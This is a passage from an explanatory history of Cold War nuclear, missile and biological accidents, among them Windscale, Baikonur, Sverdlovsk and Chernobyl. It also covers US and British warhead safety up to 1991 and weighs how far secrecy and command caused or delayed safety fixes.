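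By 10 October radioactivity was rising in the chimney. Operators blew more air through the pile to cool it, which fed the fire. That afternoon they removed a plug from the face of the pile and saw fuel glowing red. Workers pushed fuel out of nearby channels to make a firebreak and tried carbon dioxide, which failed. On the morning of 11 October they turned on water, knowing it might produce hydrogen and cause an explosion. The water alone did little, but the fire died after Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, had the air supply shut off.

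Filters at the top of the chimneys caught much of the radioactive dust. John Cockcroft, who directed the research laboratory at Harwell, had insisted on them when the chimneys were already under construction, and some of the builders called them "Cockcroft's follies". As at Oak Ridge, someone from another part of the secret programme saw a danger that the builders had missed.

The filters could not stop gases. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* puts the release of radioactive iodine-131 at 1,800 terabecquerels. Iodine settles on grass, cows that eat the grass pass it into their milk, and it concentrates in the thyroid glands of children who drink the milk. The plume moved inland, first north-east and then south-east, although a spokesman told reporters that the wind had carried the release out to sea. Staff were soon testing milk, and on 12 October officials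 began to stop its sale. *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that they destroyed about a month's production from some 200 square miles. Some children still received thyroid doses above 100 milligrays, but follow-up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer in the most exposed group.

### A partly suppressed inquiry

The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, appointed Sir William Penney to lead an inquiry. Penney ran the bomb laboratory that used Windscale's plutonium, so he was not independent of the weapons programme, although his panel included university professors. He reported on 26 October, sixteen days after workers found the fire.

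Penney blamed the second heating, which he thought had come too soon and too fast. He also found that the sensors were inadequate, that operators had no proper manual for Wigner releases, and that responsibilities within the Authority were unclear. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, refused to publish the report. He was trying to persuade Congress to relax the McMahon Act, and feared that an account of British mistakes would damage his case. In November the government published a shorter version that put more weight on the staff's errors of judgement. Congress changed the law in 1958, and the full report stayed secret until 1988.

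The government also left polonium-210 out of its estimates of the fire's effect on public health until 1983. Pile 1 had been making polonium-210 for bomb triggers, and the fire released some of it.

The accident led Parliament to pass a law in 1959 requiring nuclear sites to have a licence, and the government set up an inspectorate to enforce it. The law brought outside inspection to civil power stations but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, including its weapons plant at Windscale. The Authority created its own safety branch instead, and most of Windscale came under licensing only in 1971, when a new state company took it over.

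Secrecy contributed to the Windscale fire, because American secrecy rules denied the designers data they needed, but haste and poor instruments mattered at least as much. Secrecy did not stop officials from quickly banning local milk after the fire. The suppression of Penney's report kept the public from learning how far managers shared the blame, but people inside the Atomic Energy Authority could read its technical findings, and they shut both piles permanently.

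Mayak spread about forty times as much radioactivity beyond its site as Windscale released in iodine. That ratio is a poor measure of the harm, because iodine-131 loses half its activity in eight days, while strontium-90, which made the Mayak land dangerous for longest, takes about 29 years. The clearest difference was how soon people learned enough to protect themselves. Villagers in the Urals lost their homes without an explanation. Both governments hid embarrassing facts, but the British government could not keep a milk ban secret, and Cumberland farmers knew within days that their milk was unsafe.

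### A fuelled missile at Baikonur

In October 1960 Soviet engineers were preparing the R-16, an intercontinental missile, for its first flight from the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. Chief Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, supervised the work in person. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the weapon soon, and the managers hoped to fly it before 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution.

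The R-16 burned a fuel and an acid that ignite when they touch. The acid was corrosive, so a missile could stand fuelled for only a day or two before it needed draining and repair. On 23 October, after crews had filled the tanks, an electrical fault burst some of the membranes that kept the propellants out of the engines, and the missile began to leak. The safe course was to drain it and remove it from the pad, which would have delayed the test by weeks. Nedelin and the commission in charge of the test decided to repair it on the pad without draining it.

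Nedelin had a chair brought to the pad and sat within about 20 metres of the missile. His presence made it awkward for others to leave, and far more people stayed than the work required. On the evening of 24 October, about half an hour before the planned launch, technicians reset a sequencer, a rotating switch that sent commands to the engines in order. Because the second stage's batteries were already live, the switch started the second-stage engine as it turned back through its positions, and the flame burned through the full tanks of the stage below.

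Nedelin died in the fire. Mikhail Yangel, the missile's chief designer, survived because he had gone to a shelter to smoke. A state commission in 1994 counted 78 deaths, but other published figures exceed 120. The counts differ partly because some include people who died later in hospital, and secrecy at the time left few ways to check them. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the Soviet press did not report the fire until 1989.

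Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the country, headed an inquiry that punished nobody. Engineers redesigned the missile's electrical system, and new rules limited who could be on the pad once a missile was fuelled. The next R-16 flew in February 1961. Despite the new rules, a fire in a missile silo at Baikonur killed several more people on 24 October 1963. The site has since avoided launches on that date.

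The disaster at Baikonur resulted from a failure of command, not from secrecy. The people on the pad knew that the propellants were dangerous and that normal practice forbade such repairs. Secrecy did not keep the lesson from Soviet missile engineers either, since many of them had seen the fire or lost colleagues in it. At Oak Ridge, one officer could make the plant safer in a few minutes because others had to obey him. The man in command at Baikonur used the same kind of authority to override the safety rules, and nobody on the pad outranked him.

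### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), produced anthrax spores for weapons. In 1975 the Soviet Union had ratified a treaty banning such weapons, so the laboratory's purpose was illegal as well as secret.

In early April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the exhaust of a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that someone removed a clogged filter and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours. The story comes largely from Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the Soviet programme, who heard it second-hand. In his version, a supervisor left a note about the filter but did not enter it in the official log, so the next shift started the machines without checking.

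People downwind inhaled the spores. Inhaled anthrax resembles influenza at first, and it usually kills unless doctors give antibiotics early. Doctors at Sverdlovsk's hospitals did not know what their patients had breathed in, and some diagnosed pneumonia. A local pathologist, Faina Abramova, identified anthrax during an autopsy on about 10 April, a week after the release. The city then began giving out antibiotics, and from mid-April it vaccinated tens of thousands of people.

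Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on infected meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and people can catch it by handling or eating infected animals. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the meat explanation plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), reconstructed the outbreak without access to the laboratory. The team obtained an official list of the dead, visited graves, and asked relatives where each victim had lived and worked. They also used surviving medical records and local pathologists' notes. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Some witnesses have put the deaths at about 105.

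The team then mapped where the patients had probably been during working hours in early April. Most were in a narrow strip that ran from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. If infected meat had caused the outbreak, the cases should have followed the meat's distribution. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that, of the possible dates, the wind had blown in this direction only on Monday 2 April. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that an airborne release from the laboratory that day had caused the outbreak. They estimated that the escaped spores probably weighed less than a gram and could have weighed as little as a few milligrams.

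Tissue samples that Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg had kept from the autopsies supported this conclusion. They showed damage deep in the chest, where inhaled anthrax does the most harm. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) later used the preserved tissue to reconstruct the strain's genome in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*. By then there was little doubt that the government was responsible, because Boris Yeltsin, the local Communist Party leader in 1979 and later Russia's president, had admitted in 1992 that the military was to blame.

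If Alibek's account is right, the immediate cause was a poor handover between shifts, which can happen in an open factory too. But secrecy probably helped create the wider danger, because it let the military produce a banned weapon inside a large city without objection from residents. It almost certainly made the outbreak deadlier, since doctors lost a week in which they could have given antibiotics to people who were not yet ill. Secrecy also kept outside scientists from learning from the accident for more than a decade. The Soviet military drew a narrower lesson and moved much of its anthrax production to a remote site in Kazakhstan.

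### The reactor whose shutdown could raise its power

Chernobyl was a civil power station, but its reactor design, the RBMK, came from institutes working for the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons industry under a deliberately bland name. The ministry also controlled much of the information about the design. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry.

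The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that reviewed the reactor's design in 1991.

Like the Windscale piles, an RBMK uses graphite to slow neutrons, but it cools its fuel with water. The water also absorbs some neutrons. If more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, and in certain conditions the power rises. That makes more steam, which raises the power again. Engineers call the strength of this effect the void coefficient, because steam bubbles are "voids" in the water. A reactor with a strongly positive void coefficient needs a fast and reliable way to shut down.

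Operators raise a reactor's power by pulling neutron-absorbing rods out of the core and lower it by pushing them in. In an RBMK, water filling the channel below a withdrawn rod would absorb neutrons and partly cancel the effect of the withdrawal. The designers therefore hung a graphite section, called a displacer, beneath each absorber to keep the water out.

The displacer was 4.5 metres long and the core was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the displacer replaced the water at the bottom with graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons. Inserting the rod could therefore raise the power in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds. At 0.4 metres per second, a rod took about three seconds to travel 1.25 metres and 18 seconds to go all the way in.

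This hardly mattered if many rods were already partly inserted, because their absorbers began to work at once. Operators tracked this with the "operating reactivity margin", roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. An emergency shutdown cut the reaction strongly when the margin was about 30 rods, but the Soviet commission found that with a margin of seven it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

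An early draft of the design, from 1965, might have avoided the problem. It had 68 emergency rods and absorbers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole core. The first reactors had only 21 emergency rods, and their absorbers were only 5 metres long.

### Leningrad, Ignalina and what the operators knew

On 30 November 1975 the first RBMK reactor, at Leningrad, had an accident that damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The IAEA links it to local feedback in the core, not to the control rods. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But the ministry set up a commission, and in 1976 specialists from the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the design, called for a faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody installed one before 1986, and Chernobyl's staff did not learn the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

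They did receive new rules. If the margin fell below 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer in 1986, wrote in *How it was* that the station's staff thought these limits were meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident and had reason to defend himself, but the IAEA's group also concluded that operators did not know the margin affected whether an emergency shutdown would work.

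The rod fault appeared in tests in late 1983, when engineers started up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl. As some rods moved down from their highest position, instruments showed the reaction speeding up slightly. In December the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown could have this effect after a cut in power, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

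The designer's institute wrote to the stations on 2 February 1984, and Chernobyl's director was on the mailing list. The history website Forgotten Chernobyl hosts an amateur translation of the letter, and its date matches that of a letter the IAEA cites. Following Soviet practice for secret organisations, the letter identifies the institute only by a post-box number. The institute described the effect accurately but called it a known phenomenon. It said the effect had not appeared when all the rods dropped together, because some of them were always partly inserted. It proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the rods, and listed several possible design changes.

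The designers may have known about the effect even earlier. The IAEA's group dates its discovery to 1983, but the Soviet commission cites a 1977 proposal to add absorption at the bottom of the core during a shutdown, to offset the rise that the rods could cause. Most stations never received that change. The warning reached the director's office at Chernobyl, but nobody put the limit of 150 rods into the plant's operating rules, so the operators had no instruction that reflected it.

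During a test on the night of 26 April 1986, power at Chernobyl's fourth reactor fell unexpectedly, and operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it again. The operating reactivity margin fell well below the equivalent of 15 rods. The operators could not see this directly, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started moving into the core and the power surged. The IAEA's group considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", although it is not certain what started the surge. The group still criticises the operators for changing the test on the spot and leaving so few rods in the core.

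Four months after the Chernobyl accident, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were to blame, and did not mention the fault in the control rods. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers largely accepted this account in their first report. But some Western analysts could not reproduce the published power surge from the causes given, so they looked for another cause and identified the rod fault on their own. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987. In their 1992 report, the advisers wrote that their first account would have been different had they known about it.

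Secrecy was closer to being a cause here than in any other case in this period, because operators took risks they might have refused had they understood the danger. But classification does not fully explain the accident, since the designers were free to write to the stations about the fault, and did. They then failed to change the rods or the rules, apparently because they thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Open industries can also fail to pass on a warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and misled its operators. Other plants did not get a clear warning, and a similar fault led to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. However, a presidential commission published a critical report on that accident within seven months.

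The weapons ministry may also have passed on its habit of relying on orders. In 1990 a specialist from the Kurchatov Institute wrote that Soviet engineers had come to rely on correct instructions for safety because military reactors had run for years without accidents. That record was false, since several Soviet submarines had suffered serious reactor accidents that the navy kept secret.

Less than six weeks after the explosion, the designers announced changes to the remaining RBMKs, including keeping the control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, adding fixed absorbers and doubling the minimum margin to 30 rods. Engineers later installed an emergency system that acted in 2.5 seconds. According to the Soviet commission, the faults in the control and shutdown system, and clear proposals for correcting them, had been on record before the accident.

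## Nuclear warhead safety in the United States and Britain, 1950 to 1991

A nuclear weapon must explode whenever a legitimate commander orders it to and never at any other time. American weapon designers call this the always/never problem. The two requirements conflict because any device that blocks an accidental explosion may also block a deliberate one. Commanders worried mostly about "always", and early safety and control devices gave them some reason to. When the Pentagon first fitted coded locks to some weapons in the 1960s, the locks' batteries tended to run down without warning, and then nobody could unlock the weapons.

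The first American bombs had a separate nuclear core that the crew inserted shortly before use. If the aircraft crashed before then, the explosives might go off, but there was no core inside for them to compress. During the 1950s the armed services wanted weapons that were ready at once, so designers began to seal the core inside. A bomb in a burning aircraft then contained everything necessary for a nuclear explosion, and its design had to prevent one.

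Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear parts, and Sandia designed the parts that armed and fired them. All three laboratories worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, but the armed services set the requirements. The services also had custody, by 1959, of the hydrogen bombs stored at their bases.

### A wire in the core

In most of these weapons, a shell of high explosive surrounds the core. Detonators must set off the explosive at many points almost simultaneously so that the blast squeezes the core evenly. If a bullet or a fall sets it off at only one point, the blast is lopsided and should blow the core apart before much of a chain reaction develops. A warhead is one-point safe if such a detonation produces almost no nuclear yield. Even a one-point safe warhead could produce a nuclear explosion if stray electricity fired all the detonators together.

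Livermore designed the W47 warhead for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, which entered service in 1960. The United States had suspended nuclear tests in 1958, so when the designers came to doubt that the W47 was one-point safe, they could not test a new design. Instead, they put a neutron-absorbing wire into the hollow core to prevent a chain reaction from building up. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the crew fired the missile.

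The wire became brittle with age and could snap or jam as the motor pulled it, leaving enough in the core to turn the warhead into a dud. By 1966, according to published accounts, officials thought that about three quarters of the later-model W47 warheads in the stockpile would not work. Livermore spent four years trying to repair the mechanism, and the Navy eventually had to replace the warheads.

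A safety device caused this quality failure, and for several years a large part of the American submarine deterrent may not have worked. The Navy was understandably furious. Secrecy was useful here because the Soviet Union could have exploited the fault. The idea of a mechanical barrier was sound enough, however. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, noted in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, his 1990 report for Congress, that other mechanical safing devices had worked for more than twenty years.

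### Violet Club

Britain's equivalent was much cruder. In the late 1950s the government wanted a bomb in the megaton range, but its hydrogen bomb designs were not ready, so Sir William Penney's laboratory at Aldermaston assembled a stopgap from parts of two other designs. The Royal Air Force called it Violet Club.

The bomb's core was a thin, hollow sphere of highly enriched uranium, perhaps 70 kilograms or more. A solid ball of that weight would be more than a critical mass, so the core was safe only while it kept its shape. A fire or a road accident on the airfield could have crushed it enough to start a chain reaction. To keep the shell from collapsing, Aldermaston put a rubber bag inside it and filled the bag with steel ball bearings, eventually 133,000 of them, held in by a plastic bung.

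After winching the bomb into the aircraft, crews had to let the balls out through a hole in the casing, and they had to put them back before returning the bomb to its store. Removing the balls made the bomb live, and the crew could not then safely jettison it or land with it, so the Royal Air Force could not fly it on exercises. Crews were not allowed to start the aircraft's engines while the balls were in, because nobody knew what the vibration would do. The balls could also freeze together on a cold night, so Aldermaston supplied an electric blanket for the bomb.

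An Aldermaston official told the Royal Air Force that his colleagues were "almost completely sure" there would be no nuclear explosion with the safety balls in the bomb, but that he could not guarantee it without a trial. In 1998 a British newspaper reported that someone had removed a bung in 1960 and the balls had poured onto the hangar floor. The service had asked permission to store the bombs upside down because it worried about this. According to LABRATS, an organisation for survivors of nuclear tests, the Royal Air Force identified several situations in which the safety mechanism was inadequate, including an aircraft fire after the crew had removed the balls.

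Violet Club was also a quality failure. Aldermaston never tested the warhead and lowered its estimate of the yield from 500 kilotons to 400, well short of a megaton. One staff officer wrote that no commercial firm would keep buying a product that so plainly failed to meet the requirement. But the Royal Air Force had only one supplier, as the US Navy had with its torpedoes, and the government wanted a large bomb quickly. Despite the secrecy, the officers who handled Violet Club understood the danger well. They objected in writing but took delivery anyway. Only five bombs entered service, and the Royal Air Force had withdrawn them by 1960, although the same warhead stayed in use in a different casing until 1963.

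Between 1959 and 1961, British scientists burned weapon materials in the open in 31 trials at Maralinga, South Australia, to study what happens to a warhead in a fire. The trials contaminated the range with more than half a kilogram of plutonium.

### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its crew died. Each bomb had a yield of almost four megatons. To drop a Mark 39 in war, the crew would pull out its safing pins with a lanyard and turn a switch in the cockpit, which operated an arm/safe switch inside the bomb. As the bomb fell away, rods would slide out of it and start the arming sequence.

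As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the pins and rods out of one bomb much as a deliberate release would have. The bomb's parachute opened and most of the arming sequence ran. When a disposal team reached the bomb, its arm/safe switch was still on "safe".

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 accident in 1969. His paper stayed secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser found it while researching a book and gave it to *The Guardian* (Alabama Public Radio, 2013). The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarises the argument. Jones counted four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, leaving only what he called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could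 credibly have closed that switch.

Others conclude from the same facts that the bomb's safety system worked. The switch was there to stop a bomb from arming unless someone in the cockpit intended it, and nobody did. A Pentagon spokesman said at the time that the bomb was unarmed and could not explode. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog by arms control specialists, slightly overstates the problem in reporting that three of the four devices "failed", since one of the three was never meant to protect a bomb in flight.

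The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke up when it hit a muddy field. The disposal team found its arm/safe switch showing "arm", but later examination suggested that the impact had turned the indicator without closing the circuit. Charlie Burks, a Sandia engineer, recalled about thirty other incidents in which this type of switch had operated unintentionally.

Goldsboro was a near miss by any reasonable definition, although "one switch away" describes only how many barriers remained. Nobody knows how likely that switch was to close, and Burks's thirty incidents cannot give a rate without a denominator. But Jones was right about the engineering. The designers had not built the switch to withstand an aircraft breaking up around it, so the outcome depended partly on where the wires happened to touch.

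American bombers kept flying around the clock with nuclear weapons aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares, in Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near Thule, in Greenland. The high explosive detonated in two bombs at Palomares and in all four at Thule, scattering plutonium. None of the six produced a nuclear yield, which is good evidence that their designers had made them one-point safe. The Pentagon ended the airborne alert only after the Thule crash, seven years after Goldsboro.

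### The standards of 1968

Until 1968 each warhead had its own safety limits. A typical requirement limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, but did not specify whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Bill Stevens, who became Sandia's first head of nuclear weapon safety in 1968, pointed out that the difference mattered a great deal. If the limit applied to each weapon, the risk for a national stockpile of about 10,000 weapons was about one in a hundred.

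In March and April 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set common standards. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces them. They contain three numbers:

| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operations | A one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation per warhead, over its lifetime |
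| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire | A one-in-a-million chance per warhead, for each accident or exposure |
| Explosive detonated at any one point | A one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT |

The first two limits apply before the weapon receives its arming or launch signal, and cover detonations caused by faulty components. Normal conditions are those the weapon must survive in working order, while in abnormal conditions it may break but must not explode. Walske also required one-point safety to be inherent in the nuclear design, which ruled out relying on a device like the W47's wire.

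Suppose a country has 32 serious accidents, each involving one weapon. (The official American list for 1950 to 1980 also has 32, but the probabilities here are invented.) If every weapon meets the one-in-a-million standard, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion is 1 − 0.999999³², or about 0.003 per cent. If every accident instead leaves the weapon relying on one switch that fails once in a thousand times, the chance is 1 − 0.999³², or about 3 per cent. That is about a thousand times higher, but the country would still have a 97 per cent chance of having no nuclear explosion.

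A clean record is therefore weak evidence that weapons meet such a standard. Even if each of the 32 accidents had carried a one-in-twenty chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that none occurred. Stevens knew of 23 weapons that had been in fires without detonating, but could not infer from this what would happen to the next one. Drell's panel accepted that no amount of testing could confirm a risk of one in a million or one in a billion for every contingency.

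### Strong links and weak links

Stevens therefore wanted weapons that would fail predictably in any accident. To test weapon components, a Sandia group under Stan Spray burned, crushed and shorted them. Some results contradicted the designers' assumptions and showed that a bomb that was safe under ordinary conditions might behave unpredictably in a fire. Circuit boards, normally insulators, can conduct electricity when charred. Engineers had expected the solder in a heat-sensitive fuse to melt and break the circuit, but it could also flow back and reconnect the wires.

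By 1972 Sandia had a remedy called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. Engineers enclose the parts that fire the detonators in an exclusion region, a set of barriers that keeps out stray electricity. Arming power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal that represents a deliberate human decision, with a pattern that a fire, a lightning strike or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The other closes only when the weapon undergoes the motion of a real flight, such as the right acceleration or spin.

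The region contains a weak link, a part that the weapon cannot fire without and that fails early under stress. It may be a capacitor that stops working well below the temperature that would destroy a strong link.

If a bomber carrying such a weapon catches fire on a runway, wires can melt together and carry current from the aircraft to the bomb's casing. The first strong link stays open because the current doesn't carry the required code, and the second stays open because the bomb has not flown. If the fire lasts long enough to threaten the barriers and strong links, the capacitor will already have failed, so the bomb can no longer fire even if current gets through.

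According to the House Armed Services Committee's panel, tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate the warhead less than one time in a thousand. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is Walske's standard for accidents. If one kind of crash could defeat both, the risk would be much closer to one in a thousand, so Sandia gave the links different signals and added the weak link.

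Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended a less sensitive high explosive. Ordinary high explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. Using the insensitive kind would probably have prevented the plutonium contamination at Palomares and Thule. But it has only about two thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier or less powerful.

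Cleared engineers in a secret laboratory had found all these problems and worked out solutions within four years of the new standards, without public pressure. But secrecy had probably delayed the start, because the services did not routinely tell the designers about accidents. Bob Peurifoy, a senior Sandia engineer, later recalled that he had been unaware of many of them because he had no access to the information. Stevens did not think accidents were a grave threat until his new post let him read the reports. Peurifoy read them when he became director of weapon development in 1973, and they frightened him.

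### The letter of 1974

Peurifoy decided that every new weapon should have the new system, and that the services should modify or retire the old ones. In February 1974 he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, proposed this to Sandia's management, who were indifferent or hostile. Some managers argued that asking for repairs would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. Others said new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, or that repairs would take money from research.

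In April the two men briefed Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, who took no action. Fowler then put the warning in a formal letter that listed the weapons of most concern. One official, a former Sandia engineer, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." The Pentagon ordered further studies. From 1975 Spray took a collection of burned circuit boards around the weapons establishment to show people the danger. By 1990 his group had briefed about 5,000 people, many of them at Sandia.

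The services had competing demands on their money. Modifying the Air Force's two most common bombs would have cost $360 million by one estimate, and the Air Force was then planning to spend at least $10 billion on cruise missiles for its B-52s. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to schedule some modifications, provided they did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work on the Mark 28 bomb, the highest priority on Sandia's list, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

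The first bomb with the full system entered the stockpile in 1977. Sandia had to certify each new design before the services could have it. Peurifoy refused to sign for any design that lacked the new devices, but he had no such power over weapons the services already had.

New and old weapons in the same programme offer a nearly matched comparison. The same laboratory, under the same secrecy rules, recommended the same safety devices for both in the same years. New weapons got the devices within about five years of their invention, while many old ones went without for almost two decades. Secrecy cannot explain the difference. Authority explains part of it, because safety engineers could veto a new weapon but only advise on an old one. Cost and convenience explain some of the rest, since building a device into a new bomb is cheaper than recalling thousands of old ones.

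### The Damascus explosion

Two accidents in one week of September 1980 showed that the risk was real. In the first, on the 15th, a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from the missiles. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl. He was referring to scattered plutonium, which was a more likely outcome than a nuclear explosion.

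Three days later a young repairman was working on a Titan II missile in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The missile held more than 100 tonnes of propellant and carried a nine-megaton warhead, the most powerful in the American arsenal. *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's book in The American Scholar by the political scientist Scott Sagan, reports that the repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured the missile. Fuel began to spray into the silo.

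The local commander wanted to open the silo's hatch and let the vapour escape. Senior officers at Strategic Air Command headquarters overruled him because they feared that if the missile exploded with the hatch open, the blast would throw the warhead out. Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went into the vapour to look for a way to stop the leak. Livingston switched on a fan, and a spark from it apparently ignited the fuel. The explosion blew off the closed hatch and threw the warhead out. It landed about 200 yards away, and its high explosive did not go off.

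Livingston died of his injuries, and 21 other people were hurt. The Air Force said nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, but Kennedy strongly disputed this. Soviet officials later blamed the operators at Chernobyl in much the same way. The Secretary of the Air Force told reporters that the Titan system was perfectly safe to operate.

The headquarters had a serious reason for keeping the hatch shut, and nobody can be sure that opening it would have saved the missile. But officers hundreds of miles away made the decision, although the people at the silo knew more and had less time. The Air Force also refused at first to confirm that there was a warhead, under a policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons, so local officials had to plan for the emergency without official confirmation of what was lying in the field. The warhead dated from the early 1960s and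 had none of Sandia's new devices, so its survival counts in favour of the older designs.

### Pressure from outside

In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark called it "distressing" that the government had known the technical remedies since 1973 but had begun modifying weapons only in 1984. In 1988 Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, led another review for the Department of Energy, which had inherited the weapons laboratories. He concentrated on the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile whose warhead Fowler's letter had named fourteen years before. Bombers on alert still carried about a thousand of these missiles. Moe briefed officers and officials, but little happened in response.

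Peurifoy got his chance in 1989, when Senator John Glenn visited Sandia. After a briefing of about thirty minutes, Glenn took the matter to Energy Secretary James Watkins, who raised it with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Even then, the first result was another study. When Energy officials tried to describe the missile's problems in a routine report to the president, Defense officials objected and delayed the report for more than three months.

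The argument became public in May 1990, when *The Washington Post* published a series of articles about it and the Senate held a hearing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials told the senators that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three laboratories gave testimony that undercut this claim. In June Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert, and in December he made the decision permanent.

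The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile appointed Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes to investigate. All three were physicists and experienced government advisers, and Foster had once directed Livermore. They were outside inspectors, although they already knew the weapons establishment well.

The panel reported in December 1990 that only 52 per cent of the stockpile would have Sandia's detonation safety system and 25 per cent had insensitive explosive. It was concerned that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after people learned of them, and it traced much of this to how the Defense and Energy departments had organised safety. The service that used a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed it, and most of their members reported to that service. The Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons safety had three layers of management between him and the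 secretary. At the Department of Energy, the equivalent post had been vacant or filled by an acting official for more than three years.

The panel recommended teams of engineers to find faults in other people's designs, who could take a dispute directly to the two secretaries if they could not settle it at a lower level. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that officials would have to show that a weapon was safe, not just that there was no evidence it was dangerous.

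Its discussion of the Trident II submarine missile shows how the services had weighed safety against performance. In 1983 the Navy chose ordinary high explosive for the missile's W88 warhead. Using insensitive high explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, shortening the range by perhaps 10 per cent, or accepting somewhat lower yields. The Navy thought the safety gain too small to justify any of these reductions because its submarines and bases were so isolated. Kidder thought the W88 met the existing requirements. The panel wanted more data before anyone decided.

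In the late 1980s, faster computers let designers model a warhead in three dimensions for the first time, and they found that accidental nuclear detonation was more likely in some warheads than they had believed. Three types of nuclear artillery shell fell short of the requirements. Officials dealt with the shells quickly, and the panel praised them for it. The chain of command could therefore act quickly when it accepted that a problem was real.

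In 1991 Kidder graded the safety of each type of weapon in the stockpile. *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991), in *Science & Global Security*, reprinted his grade sheet, which gave 12 of the 30 types a D, the lowest grade. That September President George H. W. Bush took all American bombers off alert. By 1995 the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, largely by retiring old weapons, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the programme's safety.

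### Credit and blame

A defender of secrecy and command can find considerable support in this history. The people who discovered how a burning bomb might arm itself all held clearances, and they needed access to secret designs and real components to do the work. Moe thought Peurifoy would have lost his clearances and most of his influence if he had resigned and campaigned from outside. The chain of command also removed the largest hazard by ending the airborne alert. The official list has 31 serious accidents between 1950 and 1968 and only one afterwards, at Damascus. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the fire at Grand Forks, but the fall is too large to be explained by gaps in the count.

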